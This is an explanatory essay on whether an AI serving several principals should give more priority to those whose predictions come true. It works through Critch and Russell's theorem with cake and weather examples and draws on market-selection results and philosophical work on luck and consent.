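# Is it fair for an AI to favor whoever's predictions came true?

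## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial intelligence that works for several people needs a way to decide how much weight to give each person's interests when they conflict. A mathematical result from 2017 suggests that if the people hold different beliefs, these weights should change over time. People whose predictions fit what the AI goes on to observe should gain influence over its decisions, and those whose predictions fit badly should lose it. Many people find this surprising. The result concerns efficiency, and whether such a shift is also fair is a separate question that has been studied much less.

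Russell (2019) illustrates the idea in *Human Compatible*, a book on AI for general readers, with a robot that has to look after two children. Alice wants to go to the movies and is sure it will rain. Bob wants to go to the beach and is sure it will be sunny. If the robot announces either outing, one child will be unhappy. But it can promise the movies if it rains and the beach if it's sunny. This pleases both children, since each is confident of getting the outing they want.

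The example rests on an older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, according to which an agent acting for a group should maximise a weighted sum of the members' interests. The weights stay fixed only if everybody starts with the same beliefs about the world, and Russell remarks that even siblings do not. When beliefs differ, each person's weight has to change according to how well their earlier beliefs matched events. Russell calls this formula "inegalitarian-sounding" and adds that any parent will find it familiar.

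### The example in more exact terms

Alice and Bob are the robot's *principals*, the people on whose behalf it acts. A principal can also be a company or a state, as in *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), which proves the result. A principal's *prior* is the set of probabilities they assign to events before the robot starts to act. Critch and Russell assume that the principals know one another's priors and still disagree. For example, Bob knows that Alice expects rain but hasn't changed his own forecast.

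Russell's children are simply sure of themselves. To have some numbers to work with, suppose instead that Alice puts the chance of rain at 90% and Bob puts it at 10%. A *utility* is a number for how good an outcome is for a principal; let it be 1 for the outing a child wants and 0 for the other one. (This leaves out the obvious fact that beaches are worse in the rain, which is a good reason for the robot's promise quite apart from anybody's forecast.)

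A fixed trip to the movies is then worth 1 to Alice and 0 to Bob. Tossing a coin is worth 0.5 to each. The weather plan is worth 0.9 to both Alice, who expects rain, and Bob, who expects sun, so both prefer it to the coin toss. A policy for the AI is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another, where each principal judges by their own beliefs. The coin toss is not Pareto-optimal, because Alice and Bob both prefer the weather plan. The weather plan is Pareto-optimal, but so is the fixed trip to the movies, because any change that gave Bob some chance of the beach would make the plan worse for Alice. Pareto-optimality therefore doesn't guarantee fairness, since a policy can be Pareto-optimal even if it ignores Bob altogether.

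The children each expect a utility of 0.9 from the weather plan, for a total of 1.8, but only one can get the preferred outing, so their actual utilities will add up to 1 whatever the weather. The extra 0.8 comes entirely from their disagreement. The plan is excellent for both *ex ante*, meaning before anyone knows the outcome. *Ex post*, once it is raining, Alice has 1 and Bob has 0. Economists speak of *spurious unanimity* when people agree on a plan only because they hold conflicting beliefs, and with these numbers the children are a clear case. If Bob came to share Alice's forecast, he would value the weather plan at 0.1 and would much prefer the coin toss.

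### What "favoring" can mean

Suppose it does rain. Several things the robot might do next could be called favoring Alice, and it is easy to defend one of them with reasons that support only another.

The robot might rely more on Alice's forecasts. When the children disagree about whether to pack umbrellas tomorrow, it goes with Alice's opinion for the benefit of both, since Bob does not want to get wet either. This changes her *forecast weight*, which is how much the AI relies on a principal's predictions, whatever that principal's interests count for. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study weights of this sort in a model where an AI aggregator puts more weight on some people's beliefs than on others' and in turn influences what people believe. A low forecast weight does not by itself make anybody's interests count for less, though one can worry about whose view of the world spreads in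 such a system.

The robot might also just be paying out a bet. Critch and Russell describe two people who wager $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Neither would base any important decision on the answer, but it tells the person holding the stakes whom to pay. The loser is only $100 poorer, because the two fixed the stake beforehand and the result affects nothing else between them. Russell's outing is similar, since it is a conditional plan for a single afternoon. As it stands, it illustrates a bet rather than the changing weight that it accompanies in the book.

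Finally, the robot might give more weight from then on to everything Alice wants. A principal's *priority weight* is how much their interests count in the AI's decisions. In this case Alice's rises relative to Bob's, which affects both what the robot cooks for dinner and where it takes the children next week. The *priority shift* is the movement of priority weight toward the principal whose prior better predicted what the AI observed, and the question is whether this shift is fair. In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Critch described the shift as a little bet that the system settles at every time step. A principal with very inaccurate beliefs keeps losing these bets, and their weight goes "down and down and down".

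Many parents would make the promise about the weather. It is far less clear that they would then give the child who predicted the weather correctly more say over dinner. Russell's remark about what parents find familiar therefore seems to make the shift look plausible, when it supports only the bet.

A higher priority weight for Alice does not mean that the robot uses her forecasts when it plans for Bob. In Critch and Russell's result, the AI estimates how well an action would serve each principal by using that principal's own beliefs, updated on what the AI has observed. If Bob's picture of the world is poor, the robot still plans for him with that picture, while also giving him less weight. Someone who shared Alice's view of the world would say that both the poor picture and the lower weight hurt Bob. The AI tests predictions only against what it observes itself, so a principal gains nothing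 from being right about something the AI never sees.

Short descriptions of the result tend to blur these distinctions. On a lecture slide, Russell (2019) writes of "weights proportional to whose predictions turn out to be correct", which could also describe forecast weight. A reader's blog post, *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, summarizes part of Russell's proposal as "discounting people by how well their beliefs map to reality". That is closer, but it makes the shift sound like a penalty for being wrong, when it depends on how well one person predicted compared with another. If Alice and Bob start with the same mistaken prior, neither gains weight relative to the other, however wrong their forecast turns out to be.

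### Carrying a loss and deserving credit

Bob, meanwhile, is sitting through a film he did not want to see. Should he have to put up with that, and with whatever further loss of influence comes with it?

Many writers on justice now approach questions like this with the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between option luck and brute luck. *Option luck* is how a deliberate gamble turns out, where the person could have foreseen the risk and declined it. *Brute luck* is how other risks turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* gives winning with a lottery ticket one chose to buy as an example of good option luck, and suddenly going blind from a genetic condition as an example of bad brute luck. *Luck egalitarianism* is the family of views on which inequality due to brute luck is unjust. Most of these views accept inequality due to option luck, but some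 egalitarians think justice requires undoing part or all of it.

Dworkin was writing about how a society divides its resources. He did not extend the idea to a robot's principals, but the extension is fairly natural. There is a case for leaving the loss with Bob if he understood the plan and could have refused it. That case is much weaker if his parents agreed to the plan without asking him, or if he didn't know that he would lose his say about dinner by getting a weather forecast wrong.

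*Moral luck* is a different notion and concerns Alice at least as much as Bob. It is the apparent dependence of a person's credit or blame on things outside their control. In a standard example, two drivers are equally reckless, but only one kills a pedestrian, because someone happened to be in that driver's path. Many people blame that driver far more, although neither driver controlled the difference. The dependence is called "apparent" because philosophers dispute whether such judgments are ever correct. *Moral Luck* (Nelkin, 2025) defines moral luck as occurring only when they are.

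The philosopher Thomas Nagel called luck in how things turn out *resultant luck*. Alice may have had this kind of luck when she predicted rain and it rained. A child might confidently forecast rain because she studied the clouds or because she badly wanted to see a film, and we can't tell which from one correct forecast. Nagel also described *circumstantial luck*, which would cover the possibility that Alice has a barometer in her bedroom and Bob does not.

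Who should carry the loss and who deserves credit are separate questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point with the case of a man who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. He is responsible for his own death, but he did not deserve to die. Similarly, Bob may have to live with a plan he freely accepted even if Alice's forecast was a lucky guess, just as a lottery winner can keep the prize even if buying the ticket was unwise. And even if Alice is a superb forecaster, it doesn't follow that Bob should carry the loss if nobody asked him.

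### Who raised the question

The shift first appears in Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (January 2017), and Critch derived it again with Russell later that year. Desai, Critch and Russell presented a further version at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2018, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. That is the version Russell credits in the book.

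Critch and Russell mainly wanted to make AI systems easier to share. People who disagree about the world are more likely to accept joint control of a system if each of them thinks its policy looks good given their own beliefs, and a policy with shifting priorities can look better to all of them than one with fixed weights. Critch and Russell mention a family that shares a team of domestic robots when each member might otherwise want a separate team, and nations that might race each other to build military AI if they could not agree on how a shared system should behave. The shift in priorities appeals to each principal because each expects to be the one who turns out to be right.

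The complaint about fairness also comes from Critch. In the interview with Filan, Critch declined to treat the result as a recommendation and called its effect unfair to people who enter the arrangement with mistaken beliefs. Critch also conceded that the published work had explored this unfairness very little and hoped that others would take it up, but few have. Russell's chapter leaves the subject directly after discussing the two children and turns to objections against utilitarianism in general. Philosophers and economists have written a great deal about luck, risk and consent, but mostly in relation to lotteries, insurance and inherited talent, so anyone judging the priority shift has to work out which of their arguments still apply.

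### The order in which to ask

A good first question about such a system is how much the weights and the AI's decisions change. If the weights barely change, or change without affecting the decisions, there is little to complain about. If one principal ends up with nearly all the influence, the other questions become pressing. The next questions are who agreed to the rule, and whether an agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs is enough to settle whether the rule is fair.

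When it cannot, the judge has to decide whether the loser gambled or was merely unfortunate, and whether the winner judged well or guessed luckily. To answer either question, the judge must find out who had access to the evidence. Bob's loss looks less like a gamble if he had no means of checking his forecast, and Alice's success looks less like good judgment if she alone had the barometer. How people generally react to losses from chosen risks also matters, since principals may abandon a rule whose results seem unjust to them.

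Choosing a rule makes sense only after this. A rule that is right for two children in the same house may be wrong for a public agency, where most of the principals never agreed to anything.

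## Working out how far priority shifts, and why

Harsanyi's theorem covers the case in which priority doesn't shift, because its weights are fixed. It assumes that the members of a group and a planner who acts for them all rank options by *expected utility*, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. It also assumes that the planner goes along with any preference that all the members share. According to the summary in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), such a planner has to be a utilitarian, which here means maximizing a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine what the weights are.

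Mongin and Pivato (2018) note that Harsanyi was concerned with *risk*, which in economics means that the probabilities are given, as with a roulette wheel. Nobody in the group can forecast better than anyone else, so the planner has no accuracy to reward.

### A bet on the color of a cake

Critch and Russell use a cake to show what happens when forecasts differ. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide the cake, giving all of it to one of them or half to each. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30, so the second half adds less than the first. Neither cares what color the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

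An even split gives each of them 20 for certain. The robot could instead promise the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and so does Bob. Both prefer the bet, although it gives them a total of only 30, compared with 40 from a split. Their preference doesn't settle whether the bet is good for them. If they had agreed about the color, they couldn't both have preferred the bet. With a shared probability p of red, Alice would expect 30p and Bob 30(1 − p), and two numbers that add up to 30 can't both be above 20.

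A robot with fixed weights could not make the same promise. Let r be Alice's weight and 1 − r Bob's. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20r + 20(1 − r) = 20. The robot therefore gives Alice everything if r is above 2/3, gives Bob everything if r is below 1/3, and otherwise splits the cake. These scores don't depend on the cake's color, so the robot treats a red cake and a green one alike.

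The robot could still let the color decide if r is exactly 2/3, because giving Alice the whole cake and splitting it then score the same. But Bob would never get more than half, so he would expect at most 20, compared with 27 from the bet. Likewise, Alice would expect at most 20 if r is exactly 1/3. Every fixed pair of weights therefore leaves at least one of them worse off, by their own forecast, than the bet would.

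### The updating rule

Critch and Russell's theorem gives the form that a Pareto-optimal policy must take. At each step the AI has to choose the action that maximizes

w_A × P_A × E_A + w_B × P_B × E_B

Here w_A and w_B are starting weights that add up to 1. P_A is the probability Alice's prior gave to everything the AI has observed so far, given the actions it took. (Only the observations count as evidence, not the AI's own choices.) E_A is the utility Alice would expect from the action after updating her beliefs on those observations. P_B and E_B are the same things for Bob. In words, the AI multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability their prior gave to what happened.

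Alice's updated share of the total weight is w_A × P_A divided by the sum of w_A × P_A and w_B × P_B. If she and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, her share is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%, which is above 2/3, so she gets the whole cake. If the cake is green, Bob's share is 90% and he gets the whole cake. The rule produces the bet that fixed weights could not.

The ratio between the weights is often easier to follow. Each observation multiplies it by the ratio of the two forecasts, which is 9 to 1 when Alice gave an event 90% and Bob gave it 10%. If they give red these same probabilities for each cake in a series, two red cakes in a row take the ratio to 81 to 1, leaving Bob with a little over 1% of the weight. After three, he has about 0.1%. A green cake multiplies the ratio by 1/9, which undoes the effect of one red cake.

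If the principals hold the same beliefs, P_A and P_B are always equal, so the weights never change. Harsanyi's formula is therefore a special case of Critch and Russell's.

### When the weights move and the treatment does not

A shift in weights matters to Alice and Bob only if it changes what the robot does. Suppose they start with equal weights but disagree less sharply, so that Alice thinks there is a 60% chance the cake is red and Bob thinks there is a 60% chance it is green. If the cake is red, Alice's weight rises to 60%. That is below 2/3, so the robot splits the cake as it would with equal weights.

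| Confidence of each in their own color | What the bet is worth to each | Alice's share after a red cake | What the robot does with a red cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 | 90% | Gives it all to Alice |
| 70% | 21 | 70% | Gives it all to Alice |
| 60% | 18 | 60% | Splits it |

The second column explains the last one. A split is worth 20, so neither of them would want the bet at 60% confidence, and they would only slightly prefer it at 70%. The bet is attractive only above the threshold of 2/3.

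The threshold depends entirely on how much the principals value half a cake compared with a whole one. If half were worth only 15, the threshold would be 15/30, and starting from even weights, the slightest difference in their forecasts would give one of them the whole cake. If half were worth 27, Alice would need more than 90% of the weight to get the whole cake. To judge how harshly a real system treats the loser, one therefore has to know both the weights and how much the principals would lose by not sharing.

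Small disagreements can still add up. Suppose the robot divides a second cake and that one is also red. Alice gave red a 60% chance both times and Bob gave it 40%, so the ratio is now 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1. Her share of the priority is 69%, so she gets the whole second cake. Alice and Bob each expected this arrangement to beat two even splits by only 0.4, yet when both cakes are red, Bob loses half a cake, worth 20 to him.

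### Why weight follows accuracy

The reason for the rule is easiest to see from Alice and Bob's position before they see the cake. Alice counts a benefit promised in the event of a red cake at 90% of its value, while Bob would count the same promise at only 10%. It is therefore efficient to promise each of them benefits in the outcome they think is likely. When the cake turns out to be red, the robot is in the situation for which it promised most to Alice.

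Critch and Russell's proof first assumes that the AI can toss a coin at the outset to choose between two complete policies. On a graph with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other, each policy is a point. Because the AI can mix any two policies, it can reach every point on the line between them, so the points fill a shape without dents. Pareto-optimal policies are on its outer edge. For every point on that edge, some pair of weights on Alice's and Bob's expected utilities makes it the best available, and these are the starting weights in the theorem.

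The next step is to imagine a different coin, whose result the AI never sees. It comes up "Alice" with probability w_A and "Bob" with probability w_B. The world works as the named person believes it does, and the AI's only aim is to satisfy that person. The AI's expected score is then w_A times the score Alice expects plus w_B times the score Bob expects, which is the weighted sum from the graph. Serving two people who disagree is therefore the same mathematical problem as serving one person without knowing which of two worlds the AI is in.

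Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, a red cake raises the probability of "Alice" from 50% to 90% if the coin is fair. The coin determined both how the world works and whose wishes count, so evidence about how the world works is also evidence about whose wishes count.

Critch calls this coin a fiction. Taken literally, it would mean that if Alice is right about cakes, her wishes are the correct ones to satisfy, and Critch notes that many people would call this mixing of "is" and "ought" a type error. The proof does not require anyone to believe in the coin. The argument also does not show that good forecasters deserve more, which is an important limit on what it implies about fairness. Alice gets the cake because both parties wanted, in advance, to be favored in the event they each thought likely.

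Recent work in economics finds that an AI would have difficulty respecting everybody's preferences if it settled on a single picture of the world and left the weights alone. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) considers people who each regard a range of forecasts as plausible. If no forecast is among the most plausible for all of them, the planner has to exclude somebody, and even slight differences in belief can leave the planner following a single person's preferences. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) finds a similar problem with one version of the Pareto principle, the rule that a planner should respect unanimous preferences. A planner can satisfy a weaker version, limited to people with the same tastes, by keeping a range of forecasts instead of choosing one. That version does not cover Alice and Bob,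 who each want the cake for themselves. Critch and Russell's AI avoids the difficulty by never merging the two pictures. It judges Alice's interests by her beliefs and Bob's by his, and the weights move as a result.

### Would anybody place these bets alone?

The AI researcher Abram Demski noticed that the rule matches a well-known gambling strategy, the *Kelly criterion*. It gives the fraction of their money a gambler should stake to make it grow as fast as possible in the long run. In *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, Demski points out that betting this way has the same result as dividing all one's money between the possible outcomes in proportion to one's beliefs.

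Give Alice and Bob 50 tokens each. Alice puts 45 on red and 5 on green, and Bob does the opposite. The cake is red, so everyone who backed red shares the pot of 100 in proportion to their stake. Alice had 45 of the 50 tokens on red and collects 90, while Bob collects 10. These are the weights that Bayes' rule gave them. (Kelly's own formula would have Alice stake 40 tokens and keep 10 in her pocket, which also leaves her with 90.)

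Demski is puzzled about why self-interested people would bet their influence this way. The Kelly criterion suits someone who values every doubling of their stake equally, but people rarely value influence like that. Alice gains nothing when her weight rises from 50% to 60%, but she gets half a cake more when it rises from 66% to 67%. A selfish bettor would be indifferent to most of these bets and care intensely about a few. Demski concludes that the principals' bets make sense only as a contribution to the common good, since they keep the group's policy Pareto-optimal.

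This goes against the usual description of the shift as a set of bets that both sides are glad to make, but the cake example supports Demski. Suppose Alice starts with only 10% of the weight. If the weights are fixed, Bob always gets the whole cake. If they shift, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 50% and the robot splits the cake, while a green cake still goes to Bob. Alice's expected utility rises from 0 to 18, but Bob's falls from 30 to 29, so he would prefer the fixed weights. The theorem does guarantee that if a fixed-weight policy can be improved for both of them, some policy with shifting weights is better for both. But that policy may need different starting weights, and a principal who already holds most of the power has less to gain from the bargain.

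The discussion under Demski's post also includes a gentler version, in which everybody stakes only a set fraction of the Kelly amount, which reduces both losses and gains. But the AI then makes its later decisions with weights that have changed less than Pareto-optimality requires. Softening the shift is therefore inefficient, at least wherever it affects a decision.

### What the theorem takes for granted

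The principals' priors and the AI's policy must be *common knowledge*, meaning that everybody knows them, knows that everybody else knows them, and so on. Critch and Russell call the assumption about priors critical. When Alice hears that Bob is 90% sure of green, she should wonder whether he has a reason, and she may well change her forecast. The theorem applies only to disagreement that remains after the principals have revised their forecasts in this way and that the AI cannot resolve for them.

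Critch admits that this is unrealistic if Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence she hasn't. She would then want his information, and might offer him some of her weight in return. The theorem doesn't cover such a trade. Whether it is fair to settle a bet between people with unequal evidence is a separate question.

The theorem also assumes that the AI knows what the principals believe and want. If it has to ask them, they may have reasons to lie, and Critch leaves designing a system that rewards honesty to future work. The AI must remember everything it has observed, and the principals take no further part in running it once it starts. The theorem does not determine the starting weights, and Critch notes that a principal who could do better alone will not accept a policy merely because it is Pareto-optimal.

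Critch and Russell add that their approach could lead to more successful negotiations if the principals are still willing to uphold the contract after the AI has settled the bets in it. That is a big condition, because one of them will have lost by then.

### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues built a small simulation to see how this would look to the loser. They adapted FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which a robot crosses a grid one square at a time, and gave it two possible goals. Alice, the first principal, wants the robot to reach goal 1 and believes that every move goes as intended. Bob wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so each move has a 0.2 probability of taking the robot to a neighboring square it did not choose.

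In the first run, Alice was right about the ice. The robot set off toward Bob's goal in the top right corner. By frame 9 it had made eight clean moves in a row, and it turned down toward Alice's goal. Her model had given each clean move a probability of 1 and Bob's had given it 0.8, so Bob's weight relative to hers fell by a fifth each time. After eight moves, it was down to 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17% of its original size. If they had started with equal weights, Alice would have had about 86% of the total by then.

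In the second run the ice was slippery, and the robot slipped on its first move. Alice's model had given slips zero probability, so her weight dropped to zero and the robot headed for Bob's goal. Her weight could never have recovered, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. If Alice had given slips a probability of 1%, the first slip would have cut her weight relative to Bob's to a twentieth of what it had been, and about fourteen moves without a slip would have restored it.

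Desai and colleagues were concerned that losing principals might be tempted to end the cooperation. They ran 100 simulations from each position the robot passed through in the two runs, using the loser's own model of the ice, to estimate how much reward the loser still expected. In the second run, Alice's expected reward collapsed at the first slip. In the first run, Bob thought the robot had a good chance of reaching his goal until frame 9, when it turned away and his expected reward dropped sharply.

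Bob's optimism makes sense given his beliefs about the ice, because he still expected slips, and a single one would have destroyed Alice's weight. But it also means he had been losing influence for eight moves without expecting a worse result. The experiment was only two runs in a toy world where one principal's model was exactly right, and any loss looks total because the robot can head for only one goal. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a losing principal would notice the shift early enough to object.

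### The same arithmetic in markets

Economists had worked out much of this mathematics decades earlier. In *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968), Robert Wilson studied groups whose members must make a common decision under uncertainty and share the payoff, but may differ in their risk tolerance and beliefs. He asked when such a group can act like a single person with one utility function and one set of probabilities. A year earlier, in *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy*, he had found a case where a group making a sequence of decisions acts like such a person, using probabilities that combine those of its members.

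An example in Amershi and Stoeckenius (1981), *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited*, is very similar to the cake example. Two partners share a payoff, and each has logarithmic utility, so every doubling of income is worth the same to them. One efficient contract divides the payoff in proportion to the probability each partner had given to the state that occurs. If one partner thought that state twice as likely as the other did, that partner gets two thirds. The published article, *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (1983), corrected Wilson's main result by showing that sharing rules that are linear in the payoff are sufficient, but not necessary, for a group with conflicting beliefs to act as one person.

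Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, examined the old claim that markets favor traders with accurate beliefs. They proved that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, only a trader's beliefs and patience determine whether the trader survives in the long run or sees their consumption dwindle to nothing. The result can fail in incomplete markets, where people cannot bet on every possible event.

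In a companion paper, *The Market Organism* (2006), Blume and Easley give the condition for an efficient allocation, which multiplies each trader's welfare weight by the probability that the trader gave to past events. The same product appears in Critch and Russell's theorem, although Critch and Russell mention neither Wilson nor Blume and Easley. Blume and Easley call the market "a Bayesian learner" because, if the traders have logarithmic utility and equal patience, their shares of wealth move exactly as the probabilities of competing hypotheses do under Bayes' rule.

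They also show that the winner need not be right. If nobody's beliefs are correct, the trader whose beliefs are closest to the truth ends up with everything, and prices stay wrong. The same thing can happen with a shared robot. Suppose it rains on 50 days out of 100, and every day Alice forecasts a 60% chance of rain and Bob forecasts 30%. Both are wrong, but after the 100 days Alice's weight is about 790 times Bob's.

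Differences in patience raise a similar problem, though they play no part in Critch and Russell's result. According to *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), an AI that combines the goals of people who discount the future differently must also let its aims depend on the past.

### Stubborn, humble and ignorant principals

How much priority Bob loses in the long run depends more on whether his prior allows him to learn than on how wrong he is at first. The AI updates his beliefs on what it observes, and if his forecasts improve, he stops losing priority.

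Suppose again that it rains on half of 100 days, and that Alice correctly forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day. If Bob is certain that the true figure is 30%, he finishes behind her by about 6,100 to 1. If he instead favors 30% but allows a 10% chance that Alice's figure is right, his prior gives any sequence of weather at least a tenth of the probability that hers does. She can then never get further ahead than 10 to 1, however long the robot runs. Allowing for that chance is reasonable for someone who knows that a partner disagrees.

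A third Bob starts out thinking that every frequency of rain from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and learns from what he sees. After the 100 days he is behind by about 8 to 1. That is much better than being stubborn, but the gap slowly grows, reaching about 80 to 1 after 10,000 days of the same kind. He is behind only because he started out knowing less than Alice, even though he never held a firm belief that turned out to be false.

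*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) proves general results for investors whose wealth ratios follow the same arithmetic. An investor who starts with a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth survives, even against a rival who knew the truth from the start. An investor who starts with a continuous range of possibilities learns the truth but still eventually loses out to such a rival. If the truth is not on the investor's list, even a tiny error eventually ruins the investor against any competitor who goes on learning.

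Easley and colleagues also examine what happens when the world changes. An ordinary Bayesian who has all but ruled out a hypothesis can take a very long time to return to it. They propose a small correction to the update that keeps the probability of any hypothesis from falling too far. The correction does little harm if the world stays the same and allows a much faster recovery if it changes.

Their correction applies to the hypotheses of a single investor, but one could do something similar with the weights of principals. Suppose Alice has correctly predicted 20 red cakes in a row, giving each a 90% chance when Bob gave it 10%, and the bakery then switches to green. Under Critch and Russell's rule, Bob needs 20 correct predictions to catch up. If the robot never lets anyone's share fall below 1%, he overtakes her after three. By the theorem, though, if the floor ever changes a decision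 that matters, another policy would have looked better to at least one of them at the start, and no worse to the other.

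## Deciding whether agreement in advance settles the matter

The main argument for shifting weight toward whoever predicted correctly is that both people prefer this in advance, which is also the objection to guaranteeing anyone a minimum weight. If the robot refuses to make the color bet, Alice and Bob split the cake evenly, which is worth 20 to each, when both would have preferred the bet, worth 27. If the robot makes the bet, the cake is red, and Bob complains, Alice can reply that he wanted the bet too and would have kept the whole cake if it had been green.

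Critch concludes that principals who bargain over a policy must either accept shifting priorities or miss a chance to do better, as judged by their own beliefs. This assumes that their utilities cover everything they care about. If Alice and Bob also care about staying on an equal footing, the bet is worth less than 27 to them, and they may have good reason to turn it down.

### Why attractive terms matter

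Critch also has a practical reason for wanting efficient terms. Each party to a negotiation has a fallback if the talks fail, called its *BATNA* (best alternative to a negotiated agreement), and a mediator rarely knows how good that fallback is. In the interview with Filan, Critch argued that a plan with room for improvement therefore needlessly risks being worse than some party's fallback, so that the party walks away. There would then be no shared system, and so no need to decide whose interests it should favor.

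Critch wants people to share powerful AI systems partly to prevent conflict and partly because sharing is fairer. Fairness therefore counts both for and against a rule that favors whoever predicted correctly. The rule is hard on people whose predictions fail, but it may also be the reason they get a share at all.

The strength of this argument depends on what Alice and Bob would do without the bet. Suppose they would fight over the cake, spoiling some of it, so that the winner gets something worth 27 and the loser gets nothing. Each is 80% sure of winning and so expects 21.6. Both would turn down an even split, worth 20, but accept the color bet, which prevents the fight. Now suppose instead that each could buy a cheaper robot of their own, worth a sure 22. They would again turn down the split and accept the bet, but this time the bet leaves one of them with nothing when both could have done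 well. They are equally eager to bet in both cases, so we can't tell from their eagerness which case we are in.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) argues that agreement carries no weight when people agree for conflicting reasons. He considers an observer who has to judge a plan using only the preferences of the people affected and their reasons for them. A bare preference is not enough, since it may express a mere taste or overlook important consequences, so the observer has to look at the reasons. If those conflict, they pull the observer in opposite directions, and the shared preference doesn't help.

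Mongin gives the example of a proposed bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-growing neighbor. Everyone in the poor country wants the bridge, some because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward, and others because they expect too little traffic to disturb a way of life they love. Mongin concludes that an international organization should not treat their unanimity as a reason to fund the bridge, though it isn't a reason to reject the bridge either.

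Everyone in this argument can be rational. Mongin's formal version has the same structure as Russell's story of the two children. In the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, plans like the robot's promise exist whenever two people disagree about probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of a duel. Two gentlemen agree to fight at dawn, though either can back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5. A man with these values prefers to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. If each is 85% sure he will win, each expects a utility of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1. But one of them will win and the other will die, so their utilities are certain to add up to −4. Gilboa and colleagues argue that society can't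 justify the duel by pointing out that both men wanted it, though they don't argue that it shouldn't take place.

The color bet works the same way with much less at stake. Alice and Bob each expect to gain 7 compared with an even split, and together they are certain to lose 10.

Gilboa and colleagues propose that society defer to unanimous preferences between options only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of those options' outcomes. They prove that a society following this rule uses a weighted combination of its members' utilities and a weighted combination of their beliefs. Such a society would split the cake if it weighted Alice's and Bob's utilities equally, however it weighted their forecasts.

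*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that even this narrower rule can bind society to a preference that everyone would drop after pooling what they know. In Mongin's example, two people each secretly draw a ball from an urn with very few white balls, and both draw white. An observer asks whether the number of white balls drawn is even. Each says "probably not", assuming that the other drew black. After hearing both answers, the observer can work out that both balls were white. Critch and Russell's assumption of common knowledge rules this problem out.

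### Evidence or permission

An agreement can be evidence that a plan is good for the people who agreed, or it can give somebody permission to carry the plan out. In a passage from *Weighing Goods* (1991), included in an online collection of quotations under the heading *Pareto principle*, the philosopher John Broome calls the principle "an ill-begotten hybrid" of these two ideas. He thinks one should connect either people's preferences with what ought to come about, as democracy does, or their good with the general good.

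If Alice and Bob agree to bet only because each expects to win, their agreement isn't evidence that the bet is good for both of them. Such spurious unanimity is much less of a problem if we treat their agreement as permission. Mongin notes that what people decide is not the same as what they prefer, and thinks that spurious agreement is a problem for democratic decisions but not a reason to give up on them. Someone defending the shift toward whoever's predictions came true should therefore appeal to permission. But that requires the principals to have actually given it, and the theorem shows only what they would prefer.

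### Two stricter tests

Economists have also tried to repair the evidence by asking for more than bare agreement. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, add a second condition to the usual one. One plan *no-betting Pareto dominates* another if

1. everyone with something at stake in the choice prefers it by their own beliefs, and
2. there is at least one set of probabilities under which, if they all held it, they would all still prefer it.

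Nobody has to actually hold these shared beliefs. For example, a computer scientist thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success but won't risk $1 million of her own. An investor who puts the chance at 30% provides the money in return for half of the $10 million profit. They disagree about the odds, but at any chance of success above one in six both gain on average, so the deal passes the test. If two people bet a dollar each on the price of oil, the bet fails the test, because no single probability makes both sides worth taking. Gilboa and colleagues prove that the same is true of pure bets in general.

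*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) begins with a bet about a pillow between two economists, Joseph Stiglitz and Robert Wilson. Stiglitz was 90% sure that the filling was natural, and Wilson was 90% sure that it was artificial. The loser would pay the winner $100, but they had to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each expected to make $35, even though together they were certain to lose the $50 spent on a new pillow.

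Brunnermeier and colleagues count a belief as reasonable if it is a mixture of the beliefs the people involved hold. One plan is *belief-neutral superior* to another if its expected total welfare is at least as high under every reasonable belief and higher under at least one. Adding up welfare requires weighting people's utilities, so Brunnermeier and colleagues also give a criterion that doesn't use weights. A plan is *belief-neutral inefficient* if, for every reasonable belief, some alternative would make somebody better off and nobody worse off.

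### Applying the tests to the cake

These economists weren't writing about shared robots, but their tests are fairly easy to apply to the cake. The bet is worthwhile for Alice only if the probability of red is above 2/3, and for Bob only if it is below 1/3, so no shared belief would justify it for both. Under the no-betting Pareto test, the bet therefore doesn't dominate an even split. The split doesn't dominate the bet either, because Alice and Bob each prefer the bet by their own beliefs, so the test removes an argument for the bet but gives no argument against it.

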